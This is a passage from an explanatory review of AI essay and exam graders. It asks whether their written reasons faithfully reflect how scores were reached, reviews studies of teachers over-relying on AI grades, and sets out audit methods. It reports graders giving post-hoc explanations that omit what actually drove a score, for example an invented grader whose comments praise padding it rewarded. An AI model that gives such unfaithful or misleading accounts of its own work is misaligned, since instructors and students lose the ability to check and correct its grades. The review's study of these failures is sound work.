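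An argument score of 3 may therefore depend partly on which other criteria the grader scored in the same output, and in what order. A comment about the student's unsupported claims will not show this. The model may also interpret a criterion differently from the instructor, even when it scores that criterion alone. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models came closest to human raters when the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. They did worse when the level seemed to depend on knowledge that the raters had but the rubric did not state, such as what learners' essays are usually like.

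### Looking for separate criteria inside the model

In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for separate criteria in the internal activations of 25 downloadable base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models scored 75 human-marked responses from an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test has three tasks: short factual answers, emails that express an opinion, and an essay. Its rubric has six criteria, not all of which apply to every task.

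The researchers recorded each model's activations at the point where it would generate the score. They did this at every layer, the successive stages in which a language model processes text. They then trained a probe to predict the human score from the activations. To test it, they trained it on all but one of the responses to a task, predicted the score of the response left out, and repeated this for every response.

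The average R² at each model's best layer was 0.43 for the short answers, 0.63 for the emails and 0.77 for the essays. The models' activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the quality of the longer responses. For the short answers, only 9 of the 25 models clearly beat chance after the researchers corrected for the number of layers they tried.

To find out whether the models use this information when they generate a score, the researchers had to change the activations and see whether the score changed. They took 26 highly rated responses and had another language model write versions of each that were worse on a single criterion. In the grammar version, for instance, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give". Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 altered responses.

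Subtracting the average activations for the damaged versions from those for the originals gives a direction for each criterion:

$$d_c = \frac{\bar h_{\text{original}} - \bar h_{\text{damaged on } c}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{original}} - \bar h_{\text{damaged on } c} \rVert}$$

Here h̄ is the average of the activations, c is the criterion, and the denominator scales every direction to the same length. The directions were partly distinct for the emails and essays, so the models represented grammar somewhat differently from cohesion, for example. They were not distinct for the short answers, where the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable.

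The last step is called steering. While a model processes a damaged response, the researchers add a direction to its activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, d_c$$

Here m is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength of the push. If the model controls grammar separately, adding the grammar direction to a response with damaged grammar should raise the score more than adding the vocabulary direction does.

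Steering with the directions for five of the six criteria raised the score, but it made almost no difference whether the direction matched the damage. On average, the matching direction raised the score by 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the effect. Among the four criteria that the researchers could measure reliably and that moved the score, none of the ten comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction. Poor measurement could have hidden some of the difference, but even with the most reliable quarter of the directions the advantage was only 8.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the different directions all act on one shared control in the models.

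The models gave only an overall score, which weakens this conclusion. A grader that judged grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the two would also give a higher total if either judgment rose. The matching direction would stand out only if the judgment of vocabulary, which the damage had left intact, had little room to rise. A more direct test would have the model score each criterion separately and check whether each direction mainly moved the score for its own criterion.

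The models were also much smaller than those in commercial AI graders and not very good at the task, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and the human scores. However, the seven best models gave nearly the same steering result as the rest. Huang and colleagues' results do not show how models trained to follow instructions would behave.

Above all, these models generated no reasoning. A current model that discusses and scores grammar before turning to argument could separate the criteria in its text even if its activations before the first word did not. The experiment therefore tests whether models have separate internal controls for the criteria, and provides only indirect evidence about whether displayed reasoning is faithful. It does show that a model can contain distinct information about each criterion without using it to control that criterion's score separately, so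 high agreement with human markers is no evidence that each score measures the criterion it is labelled with.

### Deleting the sentences an explanation cites

A quotation can be accurate and relevant without having influenced the score. One way to test this is to delete the quoted passage from the student's work and have the model score the rest. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations*, using transcripts of mathematics lessons in American elementary schools. The models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback to pupils from 1 to 7 in 1,230 fifteen-minute segments.

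The study compared two kinds of grader. Eight smaller models had learned the task from marked transcripts, and the researchers used Shapley values to explain their ratings. Nine general-purpose language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, worked from a prompt with examples and explained their own ratings by listing the ten sentences that had most influenced each one.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are sentences and the payoff is the score. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty page one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when each sentence arrives. The Shapley value of sentence i is its average change:

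$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[f(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - f(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

In the formula, n is the number of sentences, π is one of the possible orders, P is the set of sentences that come before sentence i in that order, and f is the model's score. Suppose a text has two sentences. The model scores an empty page at 3, the first sentence alone at 4, the second alone at 3.5, and both together at 5. The first sentence adds 1 point if it is added first and 1.5 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 1.25. The second sentence's value is 0.75, and the two values add up to the 2-point difference between the empty page and the whole text. A long transcript has too many orders to try them all, so software estimates the values.

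Bueno and colleagues deleted the ten top-ranked sentences one by one and had the same model rate what was left. They conclude that Shapley values are substantially more faithful than the language models' own lists. Their averages show a much smaller gap than that suggests. Each deletion lowered the rating by about 0.018 points in the smaller models and 0.017 points in the language models. After ten deletions, either kind of model had moved by less than a fifth of a point on average. (Increases and decreases cancel out in these averages, so they may understate how much the sentences mattered.)

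The order of the lists is better evidence for their conclusion. In the smaller models, deleting the top-ranked sentence usually had the largest effect. In the language models, deleting the sentence they had named as most influential changed the rating by almost nothing on average, but deleting the sentence with the top Shapley value for one of the smaller models often changed it sharply. The language models seem to have relied on particular sentences that they did not rank first. However, in the three language models that the researchers checked against random deletions, deleting listed sentences changed the rating more than deleting random ones, though in one of the three the difference was tiny.

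The comparison has limited relevance to the essay on uniforms because the language models produced their lists in response to a separate prompt, which gave them the rating and told them it was "annotated by an expert". They were explaining an existing rating that the prompt attributed to somebody else, much as an AI grader does when an instructor asks it afterwards why it took off a mark. A quotation that a model generates before the score, in the same output, might influence the score much more.

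The two methods also explained different models, so the results cannot show which method would better explain a particular language model's score. Estimating Shapley values involves running the model repeatedly on altered text, whereas a language model has to produce its list from one reading. Fifteen minutes of classroom talk can also contain more than two hundred sentences, most of which matter very little, while a single line may matter more in a student's essay.

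The ratings were poor. Always guessing the middle rating would have given an average error of 0.96 points. The best of the smaller models did no better, and the language models were off by between 1.02 and 1.98 points. Some of the smaller models rated nearly every lesson close to 4. Even a faithful explanation of such a rating can give a teacher almost no information about the lesson.

The deletion method transfers easily to essays. A tester can remove "everyone knows uniforms save money" and have the grader score the rest. If that line lowered the argument score, the score should rise from 3, and the grammar score should stay the same. If the argument score doesn't change, the line may have had no influence, or the essay may contain other unsupported claims that are enough to keep the score at 3. Shapley values are better than a single deletion for the second case, because they also measure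 what a sentence contributes when the others are absent.

### Human markers rationalise too

One objection is that human markers could not meet this standard either. A teacher may decide that an essay "feels like a B" and look for supporting quotations afterwards. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the general case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) summarises their argument as being that people who make expert judgments often cannot accurately report the criteria they used, and instead construct explanations that are coherent but causally wrong.

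Talsania and colleagues studied this in 400 grading records from 10 tutors, who had marked 100 stories by secondary-school students on ten criteria. Each record contains the criterion scores, written comments, and quotations that the tutor linked to particular criteria. They tried to reconstruct the total score from these parts, then removed parts and recalculated. They report that removing a criterion changed the reconstructed total substantially, while removing quotations hardly changed it. They suggest that tutors may add quotations mainly to justify a score they have already decided on.

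That finding follows from their formula. They calculate how well a tutor's quotations support the score on criterion r as

$$p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{\text{marks}(r)}{\text{max marks}(r)}$$

where S is the set of quotations for that criterion. The fraction inside the sum is the tutor's score on the criterion, and it is the same for every quotation. In one record, a tutor gave a third of the available marks for "characters" and cited four quotations. The formula adds 0.33 four times and divides by four, which gives 0.33. With three quotations, or one, the result is still 0.33. When the last quotation goes, p drops to 0, however trivial that quotation was. The formula would give the same result for a tutor who weighed every quotation carefully and for one who chose them at random.

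The method also partly guarantees that the criteria will appear important. The reconstructed total is a weighted sum over the criteria, so removing one that contributes to it will normally lower it. The researchers chose three criteria as central because the total fell furthest without them, then confirmed the choice by showing that the total fell further without them than without three others. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the tutors' marks fixed and that their results describe the structure of the explanations rather than the causes of the marks. To learn whether the quotations affected the marks, they would have needed tutors to mark the stories without the quoted passages.

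Some evidence in the records does not depend on the formula. The number of quotations per criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total marks, which is unsurprising because a tutor can quote a passage to praise it or to criticise it. After allowing for differences between the stories, differences between tutors accounted for 6.8% of the variation in marks.

Sunkavalli's work on the halo effect gives better evidence that human criterion scores overlap. Trained human raters and language models had scored the same traits in two sets of American student essays. On one set, the correlations that indicate halo were 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, against a median of 0.19 for the models. On the other, they were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the models. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved because the figures shift considerably with how the statistical model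 is set up, but they give no reason to think that trained people separate criteria better than language models do. Huang and colleagues also accept that the shared control they found may mirror the halo in human ratings.

So the objection is partly right. An instructor has no good reason to reject an AI grader's comment on the grounds that a human colleague's would be more faithful. But that doesn't make the AI's comment a reliable record of how it reached the score. A colleague's comment may not be reliable either, and organisations that run large tests do not rely on such comments alone. For example, the American essays in Sunkavalli's study came with scores from two independent raters.

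An AI grader is also much easier to test than a colleague. It can score the essay on uniforms again with one sentence removed or the criteria reordered, and the new request need not include anything from the first reading. A human marker can't rescore the essay without having the first reading in mind.

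## Whether instructors catch wrong grades when reasons are shown

If an AI grader gives the essay on school uniforms a 3 for argument when it deserves a 5, the student depends on the instructor to notice, and two tendencies make that less likely. Over-reliance means accepting an AI suggestion that is wrong. Anchoring means judging too close to a number already seen. An instructor who would have given an unmarked answer 8 out of 10 may give it 6 or 7 after seeing a suggested 5, which corrects the grade but not by enough.

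The most useful experiment would have teachers review right and wrong AI grades, some with reasons and some without. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest studies either gave teachers wrong grades without varying the reasons, or varied the reasons in tasks other than grading.

### A wrong 5 out of 10

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the work marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four answers marked correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one marked correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told about half of each group that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an algorithmic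 grading system had.

Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured the distance that remained:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's grade} - \text{fair grade}|$$

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct answers and graded accordingly would have a gap of 0.

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
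|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, their subjects and their counties. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although Goulas and colleagues report that the two effects differed significantly when they analysed all the teachers together.

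The label's effect was small compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers removed only about half of the three-point error when the grade was too harsh, and 40% or less when it was too lenient. The weaker correction of lenient grades matters because AI graders are more often too lenient than too harsh. However, some of the remaining error may not be due to the suggested 5. Teachers might give partial credit for a wrong answer or be reluctant to give anyone a 2, and no group graded the same work without a suggestion for comparison.

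Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, reports that the AI label made teachers much less likely to correct a harsh grade. The experiment's main measure doesn't quite establish this, since the average gap could grow if fewer teachers changed the 5 or if teachers changed it by less.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence, but this explanation is doubtful. The researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades to perceived ability. However, teachers rated the source of the 5 on qualities such as ability and fairness after grading, when those who had left the 5 in place had a reason to rate its source as able. The researchers also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they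 deferred to it because it seemed more competent.

The effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These findings are tentative because the intervals for some of the groups overlap. If the result for humanities teachers holds up, it would be a concern for essay grading, where instructors can't check a grade by counting correct answers.

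Every teacher saw that list, so the experiment can't measure the effect of showing reasons. The conditions for catching a wrong grade were unusually favourable, because the information beside the grade was accurate, complete and quick to read, and plainly contradicted the grade. An instructor reading an AI grader's comment must also check whether the comment is true. But the teachers had little at stake. They were grading one invented exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. They might take more care when grading their own students, or less after grading 150 answers.

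The same researchers registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that would address the missing question. They planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and divide them into three groups. One would see no AI grade, another a suggested grade, and the third a suggested grade with a one-sentence reason and some context about the task and rubric. Some of the suggested grades would be wrong. Data collection was due to finish in November 2025, but the registry entry, last updated that October, still lists the trial as in development and links to no paper. The Monash article, from August 2026, describes the team's plans but no results. The trial will not isolate the effect of the reason, because the same group gets both the reason and the extra context.

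### Persuasion when the reader cannot check

Palod and colleagues varied the reasons directly. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very difficult Indian entrance examination in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers chose problems too hard for most participants to solve, so that any change in their judgments would come from the text they read.

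Participants were in five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a justification of the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, both generated afterwards by a different model.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments in which people found the text helpful |
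|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw neither, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. The one-sided justification raised both rates, but the rate for wrong answers rose by only four percentage points.

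The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It fell from 47.3% with no explanation to 41.9% with a trace, which also counts in the trace's favour. But false trust can fall simply because people accept more right answers, so it doesn't directly show how many wrong answers got through. Since half the answers were wrong, that rate can be derived from two other figures in the paper:

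$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

Precision (P) is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (R) is the share of right answers that people accepted. For the trace, P is 0.579 and R is 0.760, which gives about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% with no explanation, 52% with a summary, 58% with a one-sided justification and 47% with arguments on both sides. All five are within about a point of the rates in the table.

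The significance tests also don't show whether people accept more wrong answers when they see a trace than when they see no explanation. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other conditions only with the one that gave arguments for and against. People accepted significantly more wrong answers with a one-sided justification than with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017). The differences between arguments on both sides and a trace (p = 0.139) or no explanation (p = 0.156) could be due to chance. Each rate in the table is based on about 100 judgments and is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so traces could still make people modestly more likely to accept wrong answers.

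The last column, which bears more directly on faithfulness, shows how participants rated each text after each problem for helping them understand how the AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided justifications, which came from a second model that had no part in reaching the answer. They gave the lowest to the reasoning trace, the only text in the study that could have influenced the answer. This is what one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. An instructor's feeling of understanding the grader may therefore be a poor sign that its comment is faithful.

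Whether people found a trace helpful also affected their judgments. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they found it unhelpful.

Most instructors know the subject they are marking. Some of the study's participants were in a similar position, since they said they knew a solution and had to give it before seeing the AI's. They judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation, 79% with a summary and 64% with a trace. These subgroups were too small for the ranking to mean much, but the figures don't suggest that people who could already solve the problem needed the explanation.

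### Tutors who read the AI's reasons

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied a task closer to marking. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise. Under the guidelines, effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" isn't enough. GPT-4 also labelled each reply as effective or not. Depending on the condition, participants saw no label, the label alone, or the label with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. Everyone judged 20 replies in each condition, and the researchers made sure the AI was wrong about four of them.

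| What the tutors saw | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | Average time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 51.6% | 25.1% | 6.7 s |
| Label only | 66.0% | 20.6% | 5.9 s |
| Label and written reasons | 75.0% | 15.6% | 10.3 s |
| Label and highlighted phrases | 65.4% | 20.2% | 11.1 s |

The replies GPT-4 misjudged were hard for people too, since tutors got about half of them wrong without AI advice (first row). Seeing the wrong label raised tutors' error rate to 66%, and also reading reasons for it raised the rate to 75%. Across tutors and non-tutors together, written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced the opposite mistake of rejecting a correct label. Highlighting had no clear effect on either.

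So whether reasons help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the AI's accuracy, the change in the tutors' accuracy from adding written reasons to the label is

$$\Delta = 5.0\,a - 9.0\,(1-a)$$

in percentage points. The 5.0 is the drop in errors where the AI was right, and the 9.0 is the rise where it was wrong. With the study's accuracy of 80%, the formula gives a gain of 2.2 points, close to the observed rise from 70.3% to 72.6%. (Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on accuracy, so even this gain is uncertain.) The break-even point is an accuracy of about 64%. Below that, the same reasons would make the tutors' judgments worse.

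This calculation is rough because people might trust a less accurate AI less. But AI graders' accuracy can fall that low on the answers that matter most, as Claude Opus 4.5's sometimes did on the half-right biology answers in Gurin Schleifer and colleagues' study. Reasons that improve instructors' decisions on clear-cut answers could therefore worsen their decisions on borderline ones.

Neither group reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every label. The tutors scored slightly lower than the untrained participants, mainly because they overruled more correct labels. Their scepticism also led them to follow fewer wrong labels, but this difference between the groups was smallest, and no longer significant, when they read written reasons without highlighting.

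### Which flaws readers notice

An instructor who reads the comment carefully may still miss its flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each person saw one picture, a short description of the situation, and the model's reasoning and verdict.

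When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people flagged an error, and 66% did when it contained invented details. Only 39% flagged an error when the reasoning skipped a necessary step. When the researchers had planted no error, 15.5% still flagged one. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much as readers of flawless reasoning did.

In the plant-cell example, if a comment credited the student with a remark about pressure that the student never made, the instructor could discover this by checking the answer, but an omission gives the instructor nothing to look up. The omissions in this experiment were still comparatively easy to find, because they left a gap in the argument that a careful reader could notice. If a grader marks an essay down for dialect and its comment makes a complete case about weak evidence, there is no such gap. The 39% figure therefore probably overestimates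 how often instructors would catch an undisclosed cause.

Park and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, using phrases such as "might" or "without doubt". People flagged errors in 50% of the hedged versions, 47% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These rates appear to include reasoning without planted flaws, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms, although the researchers report that the confident tone had its largest effect on omissions. People's stated trust in the system hardly changed with the tone, so an instructor who doesn't feel especially trusting may still examine a confidently worded comment less closely.

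The task differs from grading in ways that could make errors harder or easier to catch. Moral verdicts have no answer key, and the participants were online workers with no special expertise. But the researchers asked them outright whether there was an error, which is more prompting than an instructor gets from a screen with an "approve" button.

### When checking costs less than marking

The results so far leave a puzzle, because explanations do sometimes help people catch an AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh up the effort, often without being aware of it. A person with an AI suggestion can do the task alone, check the suggestion, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. In simplified form, a person will use an explanation to check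 the suggestion when

$$v < \min(m,\; qL)$$

In grading, v is the effort of checking the suggested grade with the help of the reasons, and m is the effort of marking the work from scratch. The last term is the expected loss from accepting the grade unchecked, where q is the chance that the grade is wrong and L is how much a wrong grade matters to the instructor. If reading and checking the reasons takes as much effort as marking from scratch, the reasons give the instructor no new incentive to check.

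In five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

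This account fits the pattern Fok and Weld found across earlier studies. They compare explanations that people can check to certificates in computer science, which make a solution quick to confirm even if it was slow to find. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant when explanations are used this way.

The account fits the tutors and the Greek teachers less well. Judging a one-line reply took the tutors about six seconds, and reading the reasons added more than four. With so little effort to save, the account correctly predicts that reasons wouldn't reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't explain why over-reliance went up. Reading an argument for the wrong label presumably made that label more convincing. The Greek teachers could easily check the suggested grade by counting correct answers, yet much of the error remained. Low stakes may be part of the reason, and so may anchoring, since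 a teacher can do the count and still grade too close to the suggested 5. (Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that factors they didn't study, such as trust, also matter.) Making checking easier seems to help people catch errors without ensuring that they will.

### A short answer and a long essay

The AI's comment on the plant-cell answer saves an instructor almost no work, because checking the comment requires reading the answer's two sentences, and applying the four criteria then takes only a few seconds more. An instructor who starts with the comment also sees a conclusion about the cell wall before reading the words "stiff outer layer". Instructors can avoid this problem with little extra work by marking the answer before they look at the AI's grade.

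A long essay offers much more effort to save, but the saving depends on what the comment claims:

| Claim in the comment | Work needed to check it in a two-sentence answer | Work needed to check it in a five-page essay |
|---|---|---|
| The student makes a certain point, with a quotation | Read the answer | Find the passage and read around it |
| The student never makes a certain point | Read the answer | Read the whole essay |
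| The argument as a whole is underdeveloped | Read the answer and form a view | Read the whole essay and form a view |

When an essay is long, a grading comment is easy to check if a single quotation can confirm it. A quotation can confirm that a student discussed the cost of uniforms, but no single quotation can confirm that the student ignored it. Fok and Weld note a similar limit in their maze example, where a valid path proves that a way out exists but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none.

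Instructors are likely to catch undeserved credit more easily than undeserved deductions. When a grader gives credit for reasoning the student didn't supply and quotes a passage in support, the instructor can read the passage and see that the reasoning isn't there. When a grader overlooks something and takes off a point for its absence, the instructor has to search the essay for it, which is slow when the essay is long. Harsh grades are also the ones that Greek teachers were slower to correct when an AI gave them.

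Displayed reasons are more useful with long physics or mathematics solutions. If the grader comments that the student copied 0.15 m as 0.16 m in the seventh line, the instructor can confirm at a glance an error that might have taken several minutes to find. Confirming it doesn't show that the grader deducted the right number of points or found every other mistake.

The total amount of text can cancel out such savings. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed seven teaching assistants at a Belgian university a prototype that uses GPT-4o to score essays and explain the score on each criterion. Each explanation was short, but four of the seven worried that reading them all would take too long, and the group agreed that they wouldn't use a tool slower than marking by hand. The prototype requires the instructor to accept or edit the score on every criterion, but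 an instructor can do that without reading the explanation or the essay.

Three of the assistants thought the tool would save time on form, such as language and referencing style. One said of these, "You can almost blindly accept it." They kept this view even after the researchers told them that the AI agreed with human markers less on language than on content. A design session with seven people can't show how instructors in general behave. But if other instructors share this view, they will check the language scores least, and a penalty for dialect would be most likely to appear in those scores.

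## How to audit AI grades without assuming the reasoning is faithful

Instructors can learn a good deal about an AI grader without knowing whether its comments reflect how it reached the scores. They can compare its output with the student's work or with a human's marks, and change a detail of the work to see whether the score changes. None of these checks finds every kind of fault, so a careful institution will use more than one.

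### Checking the comment claim by claim

The easiest check is to treat the comment as a list of claims about the student's work. The instructor compares each claim with the work, applies the rubric again where a claim is false, and confirms that the true claims account for every lost point. This check exposes the false claim about the cell wall in the plant-cell comment.

In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini marked 296 students' exam scripts at ETH Zurich, while teaching assistants did the official marking separately. One student had drawn electrons as arrows next to a vertical energy axis. The model mistook the axis for another arrow, concluded that the number of electrons was wrong, and gave no credit. In another case, it wrongly stated that the student had assigned two correct acidity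 values to the wrong hydrogen atoms. Although the prompt asked for the explanation after the points, anyone who compares these explanations with the scripts can see the mistakes.

Undeserved credit is easier to miss. The model gave full marks for an equation with unbalanced electric charges. A chemist who checked the equation would notice, but readers have little reason to check an answer that got full marks, and Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out that students don't usually complain about points they haven't earned. The method also can't reveal an influence on the grade that the comment leaves out, such as a student's dialect.

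### Marking a sample first

To find errors that the comments don't reveal, the instructor can mark a random sample of the work before looking at the AI's grades, because people who see a suggested grade first tend to mark closer to it, as the Greek teachers did. The instructor scores each criterion as well as the total, then compares these scores with the AI's.

When the AI and the instructor disagree, the instructor may be wrong. One question on the ETH exam asked what mercury-203 decays into, and a student wrote "Ti" (titanium) instead of "Tl" (thallium). The teaching assistant gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting, while the AI correctly gave none.

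How much a sample can find depends on its size. If a share p of the grades is wrong and the checker notices a share s of the errors, the chance of finding at least one error in n randomly chosen scripts is

$$P = 1-(1-ps)^n$$

If 5% of grades are wrong, a checker who notices every error has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of finding at least one in a sample of 30. If the checker notices only half of the errors, the chance falls to about 53%.

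| Share of grades that are wrong | 30 scripts, every error noticed | 30 scripts, half noticed | Scripts needed for a 95% chance, every error noticed | Scripts needed for a 95% chance, half noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 149 | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 59 | 119 |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 29 | 59 |

(In a small class the chances are slightly higher, because the instructor never draws the same script twice.)

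A checker who reads the AI's reasons first may well notice no more than half of the errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, tutors who saw written reasons accepted 75% of the AI's wrong labels, although their cases were unusually hard to judge. A checker who noticed only a quarter of the errors would have a 31% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 scripts.

If a checker finds no errors in a sample of 30 scripts, that gives reasonable assurance only that the error rate is below about 10%. Even if 9.5% of all the grades were wrong, a perfect checker would find no errors in a sample that size one time in twenty. In a class of 150, that error rate would mean about 14 wrong grades.

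Sampling is also a poor way to correct individual grades. If 8 of the 150 grades are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain 1.6 of them on average, and the rest will stay wrong unless the errors follow a pattern the instructor can recognise. If 6 of the 8 are among the 50 answers that the AI gave middling scores, drawing all 30 scripts from that group will catch 3.6 wrong grades on average. But this sample won't give a fair estimate of the error rate for the whole class, and it will miss any half-right answer that the AI gave full marks. A sensible compromise is to draw most of the sample from the middling scores and the rest from the whole class.

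### Regrading with one detail changed

To check whether an AI grader treats similar students differently, the tester has to change one detail of the work, such as the name at the top, and have the AI grade it again in a separate request. Marking a sample can't reveal this difference in treatment when each grade is defensible by itself.

The tester first needs to know how much the grade varies when the same script is graded again. Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran their grader five times on the same scripts. The total, out of 60 points, typically differed by about 2.2 points between two runs, and differences of up to 5.3 points were within the normal range. A 4-point drop after a single rerun under a different name would therefore not prove that the name affected the grade. Averaging five runs reduced the normal range to 2.4 points.

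Consider an invented example. A department takes 40 essays, marked out of 20, and has its AI grader score every version of each essay five times. On unchanged essays, the scores from different runs have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.8 points. The difference between two five-run averages for the same essay therefore has a standard deviation of

$$0.8\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx 0.51$$

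A shift of more than 1 point on a single essay is unlikely to be chance, since chance would produce a shift that large in about 5% of cases, or 2 of the 40 essays.

| Change to the essay | Average shift | 95% interval | Essays that moved by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five more runs) | +0.03 | −0.13 to 0.19 | 2 |
| Different student name | −0.06 | −0.23 to 0.11 | 2 |
| Added paragraph that repeats earlier points | +0.60 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 12, all up |
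| Sentence that the comment criticises removed | +0.08 | −0.21 to 0.37 | 11 (6 up, 5 down) |

The intervals are calculated from the standard deviation of the 40 shifts. For the added paragraph, the standard deviation is 0.75 points. Dividing it by √40 gives a standard error of 0.12 for the average shift, so the 95% interval extends 0.24 points either way.

This grader rewards padding. The tester can read the comments on the 12 essays that gained more than a point and count how many mention the repetition. If most praise the essay's "development" instead, an instructor could not have learned about the problem from the comments. That would match the studies of LLM judges, whose stated reasons rarely mentioned the labels that had swayed them.

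The new name made no detectable difference, although the interval does not rule out a penalty of about 0.2 points. The result applies only to the names tested. The department would need around 200 essays to reliably detect an average effect as small as 0.1 points.

The last row shows why an average isn't enough. Removing the sentence that the comment criticised barely changed the average score, yet 11 essays moved by more than a point. Removing it may have fixed a real weakness in some essays and damaged the argument in others. To find out whether criticised sentences matter more than others, the tester should also remove a different sentence of similar length from each essay.

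Regrading reveals influences on the score whether or not the comment mentions them, but only those that somebody thought to test. It also misses consistent mistakes. A grader that never recognises "stiff outer layer" as the cell wall will give the plant-cell answer 2/4 whichever name is on it. Some changes also affect the quality of the work. If the tester rewrites an essay in dialect, human markers need to confirm that the two versions deserve the same grade. A department that tests 20 details should expect about one to look significant by chance.

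The test in the table takes 1,000 gradings. The ETH team paid roughly two cents a page, so grading two-page essays would cost around $45. Preparing the altered essays would be a far larger burden. The test is a job for a department or supplier rather than a single instructor, who may have no way to run the grader repeatedly.

### Asking for the case on both sides

An instructor who doubts a grade can ask a model for the best argument that the answer earns the point and the best argument that it doesn't, each with a quotation. This works better in a new request that leaves out the suggested grade, because a model given the grade will tend to justify it.

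For the third criterion of the plant-cell rubric, the argument in favour would be that "the stiff outer layer holds it in" refers to the cell wall. The argument against would be that the student never uses the term. The rubric accepts a student's own words, so the instructor awards the point. Asking for both arguments gives the instructor a claim to check where before there was only an omission.

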